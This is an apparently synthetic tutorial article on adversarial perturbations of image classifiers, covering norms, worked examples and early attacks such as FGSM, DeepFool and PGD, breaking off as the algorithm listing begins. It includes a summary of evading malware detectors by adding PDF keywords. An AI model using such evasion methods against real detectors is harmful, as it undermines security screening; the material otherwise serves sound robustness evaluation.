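# Adversarial perturbations of images: finding small ones by gradient search and measuring how visible they are

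## What is being searched for, and how its size is counted

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image that makes an image classifier give a wrong answer. The classifier is usually a neural network that assigns an image one label from a fixed list. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) shows a photograph that a network labels "whale" and, after a very faint change, "turtle". In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) credit Szegedy and colleagues with first noticing the effect in image classification. Methods for finding such changes have multiplied since then, and they are usually called attacks, even when there is no attacker. For *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) ran 102 implementations of 20 of these attacks.

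Security is one reason to look for these changes. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives two more: to learn how a system behaves in the worst case, and to measure how far machine vision still is from human vision. Random testing is very unlikely to find the worst case. If a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure. Finding such failures therefore requires a deliberate search, which needs precise definitions of an error and a small change.

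### Images, logits and gradients

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A colour image has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, and dividing the stored values (0 to 255) by 255 scales them to between 0 and 1. The image is then a vector x in [0,1]^d, where d is the number of coordinates. Images in CIFAR-10, a benchmark with ten classes, have 32 × 32 pixels, so d = 3,072. Images in ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, are usually given to the network at 224 × 224 pixels, so d = 150,528. The smallest change an ordinary image file can store is one step on the original scale, which is 1/255 ≈ 0.004 on the new one.

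The classifier computes a score for each class k, the logit z_k(x), and picks the class with the highest logit. The softmax function turns the logits into numbers that add up to 1 and can be treated as probabilities. It gives class k the value exp(z_k) divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over all classes j. For example, logits of 2.0, 1.5 and −1.0 become probabilities of about 0.60, 0.37 and 0.03. A loss L(x, y) is a number that measures how badly the classifier does on an image x whose correct label is y. The common choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class, so it grows as that probability falls. In the example, it is about 0.50 if the first class is correct.

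Training keeps the images fixed and uses the gradient of this loss with respect to the weights (the network's adjustable numbers), which shows how to change the weights to lower the loss. An attack keeps the weights fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the pixels, written ∇ₓL. This gradient has d entries, each giving the rate at which the loss rises as one coordinate gets brighter. One forward pass through the network computes the loss, and one backward pass computes all d entries. Researchers measure how much computation an attack takes in queries, counting each pass as one query.

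Computing ∇ₓL exactly requires white-box access, which means the searcher can read the model's weights. Carlini and colleagues treat this access as the default for evaluation because, they argue, a model that withstands a searcher with full knowledge also withstands one with less, but not necessarily the reverse.

The definition of success also varies. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one. Targeted attacks are harder because the smallest untargeted perturbation is the smallest across all possible targets. Targeted results therefore depend on how the target is chosen. Carlini and Wagner report results for each of their attacks with three choices of target, namely a random wrong class, the easiest one and the hardest one. On ImageNet, they approximate the last two from 100 sampled classes because running all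 999 would take too much computation.

### Four ways of counting

The perturbation δ is the array of changes that turns an image x into x + δ. Almost all papers measure its size with one of four ℓp norms. The budgets in the table come from *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026), which takes them from AutoAttack. AutoAttack is a fixed sequence of four attacks and the standard test on the RobustBench leaderboard.

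| Norm | What it counts | Usual budget, CIFAR-10 | Usual budget, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | number of coordinates changed | none in AutoAttack | none in AutoAttack |
| ℓ1 | sum of the absolute changes | 12 | 40 |
| ℓ2 | Euclidean length: root of the sum of squares | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| ℓ∞ | largest single change | 8/255 | 4/255 |

ℓ0 is not strictly a norm, because doubling every change leaves the count unchanged. Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once if any of its three colour values differs. Other counts use coordinates, which are the individual colour values, and can be up to three times as high for the same picture.

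The budget ε is the largest perturbation size allowed. Carlini and colleagues state the assumption behind it, which is that a change this small does not alter the true class of the image, so the classifier's answer should not change either. The values used for ε are conventions, and it is uncertain whether any of these norms tracks what people see.

### Two problems

With a norm and a budget in hand, one can ask for the worst error within the budget:

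maximise L(x + δ, y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖p ≤ ε and x + δ ∈ [0,1]^d.

This is the fixed-budget problem. Or one can drop the budget and ask how little it takes:

minimise ‖δ‖p over δ, subject to argmax_k z_k(x + δ) ≠ y and x + δ ∈ [0,1]^d.

This is the minimum-norm problem. Both it and the fixed-budget problem include the box constraint, x + δ ∈ [0,1]^d, which keeps the result a valid image. Cinà and colleagues treat the two problems as different ways to trade off a confident error against a small change. A fixed-budget attack maximizes the error within a limit on the size of the change, while a minimum-norm attack minimizes the size and requires only the slightest error.

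In the fixed-budget problem, the evaluator wants to know whether an error exists within ε. The search maximizes the loss as a proxy because the loss is smooth, so gradient ascent can increase it.

### A linear example

Neither problem has a formula for its solution for most networks, but both do for a linear classifier, and a two-pixel image is enough to show how they work.

For a classifier with two classes and an image of two pixels, let f(x) = 3x₁ − 4x₂ + b be the logit of the right class minus the logit of the wrong one. The classifier's answer changes where f crosses 0. With x = (0.5, 0.5) and b = 1, the score is 0.5, so the search has to lower it by 0.5 to reach that boundary. The score falls at a rate of 3 as the first pixel darkens and at a rate of 4 as the second brightens.

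The ℓ∞ size is the largest change to either pixel, so both pixels should move by the same amount t, each in the direction that lowers the score. The score then falls by 3t + 4t = 7t and reaches 0 at t = 0.5/7 ≈ 0.071. The ℓ1 size is the sum of the absolute changes, so all the change should go to the second pixel, where each unit lowers the score most. The size needed is 0.5/4 = 0.125. Under ℓ2, the shortest path to the line f = 0 is perpendicular to it. The score falls by √(3² + 4²) = 5 per unit of length along this path, so the distance is 0.5/5 = 0.1.

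| Smallest in | Perturbation (δ₁, δ₂) | Its ℓ1 size | Its ℓ2 size | Its ℓ∞ size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | (0, +0.125) | **0.125** | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| ℓ2 | (−0.06, +0.08) | 0.14 | **0.1** | 0.08 |
| ℓ∞ | (−0.071, +0.071) | 0.143 | 0.101 | **0.071** |

Each of these perturbations moves the image exactly onto the decision boundary, and a slightly larger one in the same direction changes the classification. Under ℓ0 the minimum is 1, since changing either pixel alone is enough.

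The divisors 7, 5 and 4 are the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms of the gradient w = (3, −4). Measuring the perturbation in ℓ∞ means measuring the gradient in ℓ1, and the other way round, while ℓ2 pairs with itself. This is the dual-norm rule. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*, prove it for every p from 1 to ∞:

smallest ‖δ‖p = |f(x)| / ‖w‖q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

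The definition of a dual norm explains why. For a vector w it is the largest value that |w·u| can take when u has size at most 1 in the original norm, as *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) sets out. A perturbation of size ε can thus move a linear score by at most ε‖w‖q (Hölder's inequality), and to move it by |f(x)| one needs at least |f(x)|/‖w‖q. The bound is tight, because for p > 1 the following perturbation attains it:

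δ = −f(x) · sign(w) · |w|^(q−1) / ‖w‖q^q, coordinate by coordinate.

*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) traces this projection formula to Melachrinoudis (1997). With q = 2, the change in each coordinate is proportional to the gradient there. With q = 1, only the signs of the gradient matter, so every coordinate with a nonzero gradient moves by the same amount. As p approaches 1 from above, q grows without limit and the change concentrates entirely on the coordinate whose gradient is largest in magnitude.

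The rule also solves the fixed-budget problem. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 can lower the score by at most 0.05 × 7 = 0.35, so no perturbation within that budget causes an error. A budget of 0.08 can lower it by as much as 0.56, which is enough to cause one.

The formula ignores the box, which limits pixel values to between 0 and 1. Suppose the second pixel were at 0.95 instead, with b adjusted so that the score is still 0.5. That pixel can rise by only 0.05, which lowers the score by 0.2. The first pixel must then change by 0.1 to remove the other 0.3, so the smallest ℓ1 change grows from 0.125 to 0.15. Real photographs have many pixels near black or white, and the limit matters most for perturbations that change a few pixels by a lot.

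With more than two classes, there is one such line, or hyperplane in higher dimensions, for every wrong class. To find the nearest, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues divide each logit gap by the norm of the corresponding difference in gradients and take the smallest result. The nearest boundary may not belong to the class with the second-highest logit. If that class has a gap of 0.5 and a gradient-difference norm of 5, its boundary is at distance 0.1, while a class with a gap of 0.8 and a norm of 10 has its boundary at distance 0.08.

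In a deep network the gradient changes from point to point, so the rule holds only for a linear approximation around the current image. It gives a good direction for a short step, and then the search has to recompute the gradient.

The same geometry shows how much that gradient helps. A random direction in d dimensions typically has only about 1/√d of its length along w, so random noise has to be roughly √d times as long as the best perturbation to move the image equally far along w. For ImageNet, √d is about 388. Franceschi and colleagues derive bounds of this order for linear classifiers and for others whose decision boundary is nearly flat around the image. They then tested the prediction on the deep network VGG-19 with 200 ImageNet pictures, using a 1.5% chance of a changed answer as the threshold. The prediction held well for every p they tried, though they could only estimate the smallest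 perturbation, using the DeepFool algorithm.

### Converting between units

In two dimensions the sizes in the table above differ by at most a factor of two. In 150,528 dimensions they can differ by far more. Changing every coordinate of an ImageNet picture by ±4/255 uses exactly the ℓ∞ budget, but the ℓ2 length of this perturbation is 4/255 × √150,528 ≈ 0.0157 × 388 ≈ 6.1, twice the usual ℓ2 budget of 3.0. Its ℓ1 size is about 2,361, against a budget of 40. On CIFAR-10, a change of ±8/255 everywhere has an ℓ2 length of 1.74 (budget 0.5) and an ℓ1 size of 96 (budget 12).

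The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets each allow perturbations that the other excludes, and robustness within one does not guarantee robustness within the other. An ℓ2 budget of 3.0 allows nine coordinates to go from 0 to 1, a change more than sixty times as large as the ℓ∞ budget allows in any coordinate. Spread evenly over the picture, the same 3.0 allows a change of only about two steps on the 0-to-255 scale per coordinate, which is less than the ℓ∞ budget allows.

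The ℓ2 length of a perturbation also depends on the image's resolution. A network that takes 299 × 299 pixel images has 268,203 input coordinates, so changing each one by ±4/255 gives an ℓ2 length of 8.1. ℓ∞ figures can be compared across resolutions, but ℓ2 figures mean little without the input size.

Papers also differ in scale. An ℓ2 budget of 3.0 on pixel values from 0 to 1 becomes 765 on values from 0 to 255. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues divide the ℓ2 length of the perturbation by that of the image, so their results are ratios, and readers cannot compare them with a budget of 0.5 or 3.0 without knowing the images' ℓ2 lengths.

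### From distances to a curve

Suppose a minimum-norm search on five test images returns ℓ2 distances of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.5. The zero belongs to an image that the classifier already gets wrong. At a budget of 0 the accuracy is four in five, the ordinary or "clean" accuracy. At a budget of 0.25 three images survive, at 0.5 two, and at 1.5 none. Robust accuracy at budget ε is the share of images whose distance exceeds ε:

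ρ(ε) = (number of test images with d(x) > ε) / (number of test images).

The robustness–perturbation curve plots robust accuracy against ε. It steps down at the smallest adversarial distance found for each image, so running a minimum-norm attack once per image gives the whole curve. A fixed-budget attack gives only one point for each budget it is run at. Cinà and colleagues turn a fixed-budget attack into a minimum-norm one by doing a line search over ε for each image, which requires extra queries.

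A leaderboard that ranks models at a single value of ε can mislead, because their order can change at other values. Scionis and colleagues compare two CIFAR-10 models under ℓ2. At the usual budget of 0.5, one classifies 70.3% of images correctly under attack and the other 58.9%, but as the budget grows, the second overtakes the first. When they ranked their 20 CIFAR-10 models with AutoAttack at a range of ℓ2 budgets, 17 moved by at least five places.

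The choice of norm can matter even more than the choice of ε, so calling a model "robust" without naming the norm tells readers very little. One model in the same collection went through adversarial training (training on perturbed images) with ℓ∞ perturbations. It has 66.7% robust accuracy at the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and 7.8% at the ℓ1 budget of 12. Another model, trained against ℓ1 perturbations, has 35.7% at the same ℓ∞ budget and 51.7% at the same ℓ1 budget.

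### Why every attack gives an upper bound

A successful attack returns a perturbation that anyone can check by adding it to the image and confirming that the classifier gives the wrong label. The size of that perturbation is an upper bound on the true minimum distance. The true minimum may well be smaller, but we can't determine by how much from the attack's output.

In the two-pixel example, a search that only darkens the first pixel finds an error at an ℓ2 distance of 0.5/3 ≈ 0.167, although the true minimum distance is 0.1. An evaluator who relied on that search with a budget of 0.12 would wrongly record the image as robust. Across a test set, overestimated distances can only raise the robust accuracy curve, so the robust accuracy measured with an attack is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy on those images.

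The gap can be large even for a respected test. On one ImageNet model, AutoAttack left 20.3% of the images correctly classified at an ℓ2 budget of 3.0. Scionis and colleagues ran a combination of minimum-norm attacks on the same model, with 12,000 queries per image, and lowered this to 15.5%. Nearly five points of the apparent robustness were therefore errors that AutoAttack had missed. The 15.5% is also only an upper bound on the model's true robust accuracy.

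Establishing a lower bound on the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation requires proving that the network makes no error within some distance of the image. Carlini and Wagner call this approach sound but much harder to carry out, and Carlini and colleagues add that the computation is often infeasible even for networks of modest size. Most published robustness figures are therefore based on attacks alone.

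This one-sidedness affects comparisons between models. To save queries, Scionis and colleagues suggest first attacking a new model with few queries. If its curve already lies below the curve that a thorough attack gave for an established model, the new model can be rejected, since more queries can only lower its curve further. This rule is sound for ranking models by the results in hand. It does not prove that the established model is more robust, because that model's curve is also an upper bound, and a better search might still lower it below the new model's.

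## The first algorithms, 2013 to 2016

Later attacks build on five published between 2013 and 2015. All five follow the gradient of some score with respect to the pixels, but they keep different norms small. Most recompute the gradient many times, while one computes it only once. They were tested on networks that are small by today's standards, so the figures in this section are historical. Many come from MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits in 28 × 28 grey pixels (d = 784).

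### Descent within a distance limit

The earliest of the five came out of work on spam and malware filters. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper that first appeared in 2013, considered a detector that computes a score g(x) and flags a file as malicious when g(x) is 0 or more. The searcher starts from a malicious sample x⁰ and lowers the score as far as a distance limit allows:

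minimise g(x) over x, subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max.

Biggio and colleagues set a fixed limit on the size of the change rather than looking for the smallest one. They preferred this because if a sample only just crosses the boundary, the defender can easily catch it again by moving the threshold slightly.

Each iteration computes the gradient of g at the current point, scales it to length 1 and takes a fixed-size step in the opposite direction. If the new point lies beyond d_max, the algorithm projects it back onto the edge of the permitted region. The search ends when g has almost stopped falling. Each iteration requires one forward and one backward pass.

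In a demonstration on MNIST, they attacked a linear support vector machine trained on 100 images to distinguish 3s from 7s. They limited the total change to the image, measured as ℓ1 distance, to 5,000 grey levels, or about 6 per pixel on average. Each step used 10 levels, so 500 steps reached the limit. The classifier labelled the altered 3 as a 7, although the image looked only faintly like a 7.

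Their main test was on PF files, described by how many times each of about 100 keywords appeared. The attack could add keywords but not remove any. Five to ten additions were almost always enough to get past a linear classifier. A linear score has the same gradient everywhere, so the attack kept adding the keyword with the largest weight until its count reached the cap, then moved on to the next. This is the ℓ1 solution from the two-pixel example, with the cap on each count replacing the box constraint.

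In the same test, the search missed many of the neural networks' errors, which made the networks seem far more robust. A network's output, g, was a sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and its gradient contains the factor g(1 − g). That factor is 0.25 at g = 0.5 and only about 0.001 at g = 0.999. For most malicious samples, the network was so confident that g was practically flat around them, and the search stopped after a few iterations. Biggio and colleagues then added a term to the objective that pulls the sample towards known harmless files, and many more samples got past the networks.

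The 2013 method covers two classes. *Wild Patterns* (2017) describes its extension to many, with an untargeted and a targeted version.

### Trading distance against loss

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, worked on the minimum-norm problem instead. They wanted the shortest ℓ2 perturbation that makes a network give a chosen wrong label l. In place of the condition on the label they used a loss, which gives the search a slope to follow:

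minimise c‖δ‖ + L(x + δ, l) over δ, subject to x + δ ∈ [0,1]^d.

The loss here contains the target label, so lowering it makes the target more probable. The constant c sets how heavily distance is penalized. A line search tries different values of c and repeats the whole optimization for each one, using box-constrained L-BFGS. This general-purpose optimizer estimates curvature from its last few gradients and keeps every pixel between 0 and 1.

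The two-pixel example shows how c affects the length of the perturbation. The calculation uses cross-entropy as the loss and Carlini and Wagner's restatement of the method, which squares the length of δ and makes the arithmetic easier. With c = 50, the perturbation has length 0.03, well short of the boundary at 0.1. With c = 5, it has length 0.19, enough to cause the error but nearly twice what is needed. With c = 12.5, it ends exactly on the boundary. When c multiplies the distance, the largest c that works gives the shortest perturbation, although Szegedy and colleagues write that they look for the smallest.

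This procedure gives an approximation of the minimum, because the loss of a neural network is not convex and the optimizer can settle in a region that is not the lowest. It would give the exact minimum if the loss were convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest region).

Even so, the perturbations were very small. Szegedy and colleagues report that they found one for every image they tried, on every network. They made AlexNet, an ImageNet network from 2012, label a varied set of pictures "ostrich". The root-mean-square change per coordinate (the ℓ2 length divided by √d) averaged 0.0065 over 64 images, or about 1.7 steps on the 0-to-255 scale. On MNIST, making two networks with two hidden layers misclassify every training image took average distortions of 0.058 and 0.065 in the same unit, which multiplied by √784 = 28 give ℓ2 lengths of 1.6 and 1.8. Random noise some 16 times as large left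 about half the digits correctly classified, even though people could hardly read them.

Szegedy and colleagues also tested the perturbed images on networks they had not attacked. Test images altered so that one small MNIST network misclassified all of them caused a 5.9% error rate in a second network, trained on the other half of the data. Enlarging the perturbations from 0.06 to 0.1 raised the error rate to 43%, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size. So the perturbations' effect was not specific to one training run, though it was much weaker on the second network.

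They tentatively suggested that the errors might lie in very improbable "pockets" spread densely among the ordinary images, much as the rational numbers lie among the reals. They also calculated upper bounds on how much each of AlexNet's eight layers could amplify a change in its input. The bounds range from 2.75 to 11, and their product is about 790,000. Small bounds would have ruled out such perturbations, but bounds this large neither rule them out nor prove that they exist.

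### One step along the sign of the gradient

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, rejected the idea of pockets and argued for a simpler cause, that networks behave too much like linear functions. They started from the ℓ∞ case of the dual-norm rule, in which a step of ε along the signs of the weights raises a linear score w·x by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. This increase is εmn for n coordinates with an average absolute weight of m, so it grows with n while the ℓ∞ size of the perturbation stays at ε.

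If the average weight is 0.01 and every coordinate moves by one step, 1/255, the score changes by 0.03 for an MNIST digit and by 5.9 for an ImageNet picture. This assumes that weights stay the same size as images get larger. If the Euclidean length of w stays the same instead, the average weight shrinks and the change in score grows with √n. The change is then still about 14 times as large for the ImageNet picture as for the digit.

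Modern networks are not linear, but their designers often choose components that are nearly so, because such networks are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore treated the training loss as linear around the image and applied the same rule:

δ = ε sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It takes two queries, one forward pass and one backward pass, and the user sets ε in advance. For a linear two-class model it is exact, so it finds an error whenever one exists within ε. In the two-pixel example, it changes the pixels by (−ε, +ε), which is the direction of the ℓ∞ solution.

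Goodfellow and colleagues illustrated the exact case with logistic regression, a linear two-class model, on MNIST 3s and 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25. On all ten digits at the same ε, a linear softmax classifier got 99.9% of images wrong, and a maxout network (a deep network built from piecewise linear units) got 89.4% wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its mistakes. On CIFAR-10, ε = 0.1 gave an error rate of 87.15%. They had rescaled the pixel values, so this ε does not correspond to a budget such as 8/255.

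An ε of 0.25 is a quarter of the range from black to white. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" justifies this size by noting that MNIST pixels are practically all ink or no ink and that people can still read the digits. The change is still large. If every pixel moves by 0.25, the root-mean-square distortion is 0.25, about four times what L-BFGS needed on the small MNIST networks of Szegedy and colleagues. The models differ, and FGSM doesn't try to minimize ℓ2 length, but the gap shows how much larger its perturbations are in exchange for speed.

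FGSM's speed made adversarial training practical. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on an equal mixture of the ordinary loss and the loss on freshly computed FGSM images. Its error on FGSM images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. They measured this with the same single-step attack they had used in training, so the result is weak evidence of how well the network would resist a better search.

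### How well the linear explanation holds up

Goodfellow and colleagues supported their account with two further observations. They moved one digit image along the FGSM direction and plotted the ten logits, which formed almost straight line segments. The wrong answers filled one long continuous stretch, whereas they would have been scattered if adversarial examples lay in pockets. They also compared the mistakes of different models. When a maxout network and a linear softmax classifier both got an image wrong, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. A network of radial basis functions, which is much less linear, chose the same wrong class as the maxout network 54.3% of the time when both were wrong. They concluded that linear behaviour accounts for a large part of the shared errors, but not all of them.

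These tests used MNIST, where each digit sits in the middle of the frame. Luo, Boix and colleagues (2015), in *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples*, examined the same question on three ImageNet networks. If a network were linear everywhere, its response to the perturbation alone would equal the change the perturbation causes when added to a photograph. They found no relation between these two quantities. Close to the photograph, however, a straight line described the change in score well, with errors orders of magnitude smaller. The part of the perturbation on the object lowered accuracy almost as much as the whole perturbation did, while the part on the background lowered it far less. Luo and colleagues therefore claim linearity only for small changes in regions where the network recognizes an object.

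*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) computes the exact linear pieces that a network passes through along a line. An image and its FGSM version lay on different pieces, and the network was less linear along the FGSM direction than along a random one. The paper presents this as refuting the linear explanation, and it does refute the strict version, in which both images lie on one piece. But crossing between pieces does not show how much the slope changes, and if the slopes are similar, a linear estimate can still point the search in the right direction.

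*Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) reports that the pocket theory had lost support by then because other work had found that the errors fill dense regions. It also describes a newer account, in which networks rely on features that do predict the label but that small changes can easily disrupt. Whichever account is right, an attack only needs the linear approximation to be good over the length of its step.

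### When the model curves

A model with a single pixel is enough to show how that approximation fails. Let s be the change in the pixel, and let the score be

f(s) = 0.5 − 5s + 10s².

At s = 0 the score and its slope match those of the two-pixel example along its steepest direction, so a linear estimate again puts the boundary at 0.1. The squared term moves the actual boundary to 0.138. The score then stays negative until s = 0.362, after which the classifier is correct again.

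FGSM with ε = 0.1 leaves the score at 0.1 and finds no error. It succeeds with ε = 0.2 but fails again with ε = 0.4, because the larger step passes over the whole range in which the classifier is wrong. The error is still within the budget, since a budget of 0.4 also permits a change of 0.2. An evaluator who relied on FGSM could therefore see robust accuracy rise as the budget grows, although true robust accuracy never does. In larger images, the signs of the gradient can also change along the way, so the direction computed at the start may be wrong by the end.

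Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran into this on real networks. On some datasets FGSM could not get every image misclassified, even at very large ε.

### Repeated projection onto the boundary

Their own method, DeepFool, computes the length of each step from the score and then recomputes the gradient. For two classes, each step is the shortest ℓ2 move to the boundary of the current linear approximation:

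δᵢ = −f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ) / ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖₂², xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ + δᵢ.

It repeats this until the label changes. The steps tend to converge to the boundary without crossing it, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply the total perturbation by 1.02 at the end.

On the linear example, a single step gives (−0.06, +0.08), the exact ℓ2 solution. On the curved example, the first step reaches 0.1, where the score is still 0.1 but the slope has dropped from 5 to 3. The next two steps reach 0.133 and 0.1381, just short of the boundary, and the extra 2% moves the pixel across it.

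With more than two classes, DeepFool linearizes the boundary with every wrong class and steps to the nearest boundary. This requires the gradient of every logit, so an iteration over all classes takes ten backward passes on CIFAR-10 and a thousand on ImageNet. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report that DeepFool needed fewer than three iterations on average for networks of the time.

The dual-norm rule adapts DeepFool's step to other norms. For ℓ∞ on a linear two-class model, the step has the same direction as FGSM's. The only difference is that DeepFool computes the step's length.

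DeepFool is greedy and is not guaranteed to find the shortest perturbation. It stops the first time it crosses the decision boundary and does not search along the boundary for a closer point.

### Changing a few pixels completely

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, introduced a targeted attack that tries to limit the number of pixels it changes, unlike the image attacks described so far. It computes the derivative of every class output with respect to every pixel, a table called the Jacobian. For each pixel i, it keeps aᵢ, the rate at which the target class's output rises as the pixel brightens, and bᵢ, the sum of the rates for all the other classes. A pixel is useful if aᵢ is positive and bᵢ is negative, and its score is then aᵢ·|bᵢ|. The map of these scores is called an adversarial saliency map.

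Very few single pixels pass both tests, so the attack looks at pairs. It picks the pair p, q with the largest value of

−(a_p + a_q)(b_p + b_q), with the first sum positive and the second negative.

Papernot and colleagues give an example in which one pixel has a = 5 and b = 0.1, and another has a = −0.5 and b = −6. Each pixel fails one of the tests, but their sums, a = 4.5 and b = −5.9, pass both, and the pair scores 26.6. The attack turns both pixels fully white, removes them from the search, recomputes the Jacobian and repeats until the network outputs the target label or the attack reaches the limit on changed pixels.

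They took the derivatives just before the softmax because the softmax made them extreme and less informative. Biggio and colleagues had encountered a related problem with the sigmoid.

The experiment covered 30,000 MNIST digits with nine target classes each, for a total of 270,000 attempts. The network classified 99.4% of clean test images correctly. When at most 14.5% of the pixels could be changed, 97.1% of the attempts succeeded. The successful attempts changed an average of 4.02% of the pixels, about 32 of the 784, and each took less than a second. Darkening pixels instead of brightening them worked in only 64.7% of cases.

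Papernot and colleagues saw no reason why the method should not work on larger networks, but the amount of computation is an obstacle. The first round compares about 307,000 pairs of pixels for an MNIST digit, and more than 11 billion pairs for an ImageNet picture with 150,528 coordinates.

They also asked 349 people recruited online to read the altered digits. People named 95.3% of the unaltered digits correctly, about 90% when up to 14.29% of the pixels had changed, and 71% when more had changed. This shows that the digits remained legible, but not that the changes were invisible, and white dots on a black background are easy to see. Changing 32 pixels from black to white has an ℓ∞ size of 1, the largest possible, and an ℓ2 length of 5.7, more than three times the average that L-BFGS needed on the small MNIST networks.

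### The methods side by side

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared DeepFool, FGSM and L-BFGS on the same networks. Sizes in the table are the ℓ2 length of the perturbation divided by that of the image, averaged over the test set. Times are per image, on a 2015 laptop for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and on a graphics card for ImageNet.

| Network | DeepFool | FGSM | L-BFGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20 (110 ms) | 1.0 (20 ms) | 0.25 (over 4 s) |
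| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.11 (50 ms) | 0.39 (10 ms) | 0.12 (over 2 s) |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 (1,100 ms) | 0.12 (180 ms) | 0.024 (over 50 s) |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.030 (220 ms) | 0.13 (50 ms) | 0.039 (over 7 s) |
| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 0.0027 (510 ms) | 0.035 (50 ms) | not reported |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.0019 (800 ms) | 0.047 (80 ms) | not reported |

DeepFool found slightly shorter perturbations than L-BFGS did, and it ran at least 30 times faster. FGSM was the fastest, but its perturbations were 3.5 to 25 times as long as DeepFool's.

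That last comparison puts FGSM at a disadvantage because the table measures ℓ2 length, while FGSM is designed for ℓ∞. FGSM also used a single ε for all images, the smallest that got 90% of them misclassified, so it changed easily misclassified images far more than necessary. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured both methods in ℓ∞ on the four smaller networks, FGSM's perturbations were only two to three times as large. Part of that gap comes from the shared ε, and the rest from taking a single step.

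Such gaps can reverse a conclusion about a model. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained the four smaller networks a little further on perturbed images. Training on DeepFool images made the networks more robust, by about 50% on MNIST and 40% for Network in Network, as measured by DeepFool. Training on FGSM images could make them less robust, and it raised the error on clean images in every case, from 11.5% to 21.2% for Network in Network. In a separate run with FGSM training, the researchers measured robustness with both attacks. FGSM overstated the effect of the training and missed an initial loss of robustness that DeepFool detected. DeepFool is a biased measure for networks trained on its own images, but it was the more demanding test for the network trained on FGSM images.

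### When the changes become visible

In these comparisons, a smaller norm counts as a better result. Luo and colleagues looked at whether the norm indicates when people start to notice a perturbation. They enlarged L-BFGS and sign perturbations of ImageNet pictures step by step and judged by eye when the change began to show, using a few hundred examples. The figures below are on the 0-to-255 scale.

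| Perturbation | Average change per pixel when it becomes visible | Largest change when it becomes visible |
|---|---|---|
| L-BFGS | about 15 | about 100 |
| Sign of the gradient | about 15 | about 15 |

The two thresholds for the sign method are equal because it changes every pixel by the same amount. L-BFGS concentrates its changes on the object, so a few pixels can change a lot while the average change stays low. Luo and colleagues call these values rough and say the values depend on the image and the network. They ran no controlled test with outside observers.

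Within these limits, the true class was still among the networks' top five guesses for between 10% and 20% of the images. Luo and colleagues inferred that some images have no imperceptible adversarial perturbation, but failing to find one does not prove that none exists.

The thresholds show the risk of using one norm for every attack. An ℓ∞ limit of 50 would allow sign perturbations that Luo and colleagues could plainly see, and exclude some L-BFGS perturbations that they could not.

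## Searching within a fixed budget

FGSM uses its whole budget in one step, so it can miss an image that the model misclassifies if the gradient changes along the way. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps, recomputing the gradient after each one and moving the image back if it has left the permitted region. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, call PGD the most popular white-box attack.

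### From one step to many

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, repeated the FGSM step with a small step size α. After each step they clipped every pixel value so that it stayed within ε of the original and inside the valid range:

x⁰ = x, xᵗ⁺¹ = Clip(xᵗ + α sign(∇ₓL(xᵗ, y))).

They called this the basic iterative method. Each step changed every value by 1 on the 0-to-255 scale, and the number of steps was the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, where ε is the budget. A budget of 8 therefore gave 10 steps, two more than it takes to reach the edge of the permitted region.

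Kurakin and colleagues tried the method on Inception v3, an ImageNet network, with all 50,000 validation images. FGSM halved the network's accuracy at the smallest budget, 2, but accuracy fell little further as the budget grew to 32. It came close to zero only at 128, where people could not recognize the pictures either. The basic iterative method did better than FGSM at budgets below 48 and then stopped improving. Because untargeted errors on ImageNet are often trivial, such as confusing two breeds of sled dog, Kurakin and colleagues also tried a targeted version, which steps towards the class the network considers least likely. This version made the network misclassify most images even at small budgets.

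Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, pointed out that this procedure, which increases the loss, is essentially projected gradient descent (PGD) on the negative of the loss. They also started the search from random points around the image. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) describes its basic iterative method as ℓ∞ PGD without a random start, while the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) lists the random start as an option. A paper that reports PGD results therefore needs to give its settings.

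### The algorithm line by line

The user supplies an image x with label y, a budget ε, a step size α and a number of steps.

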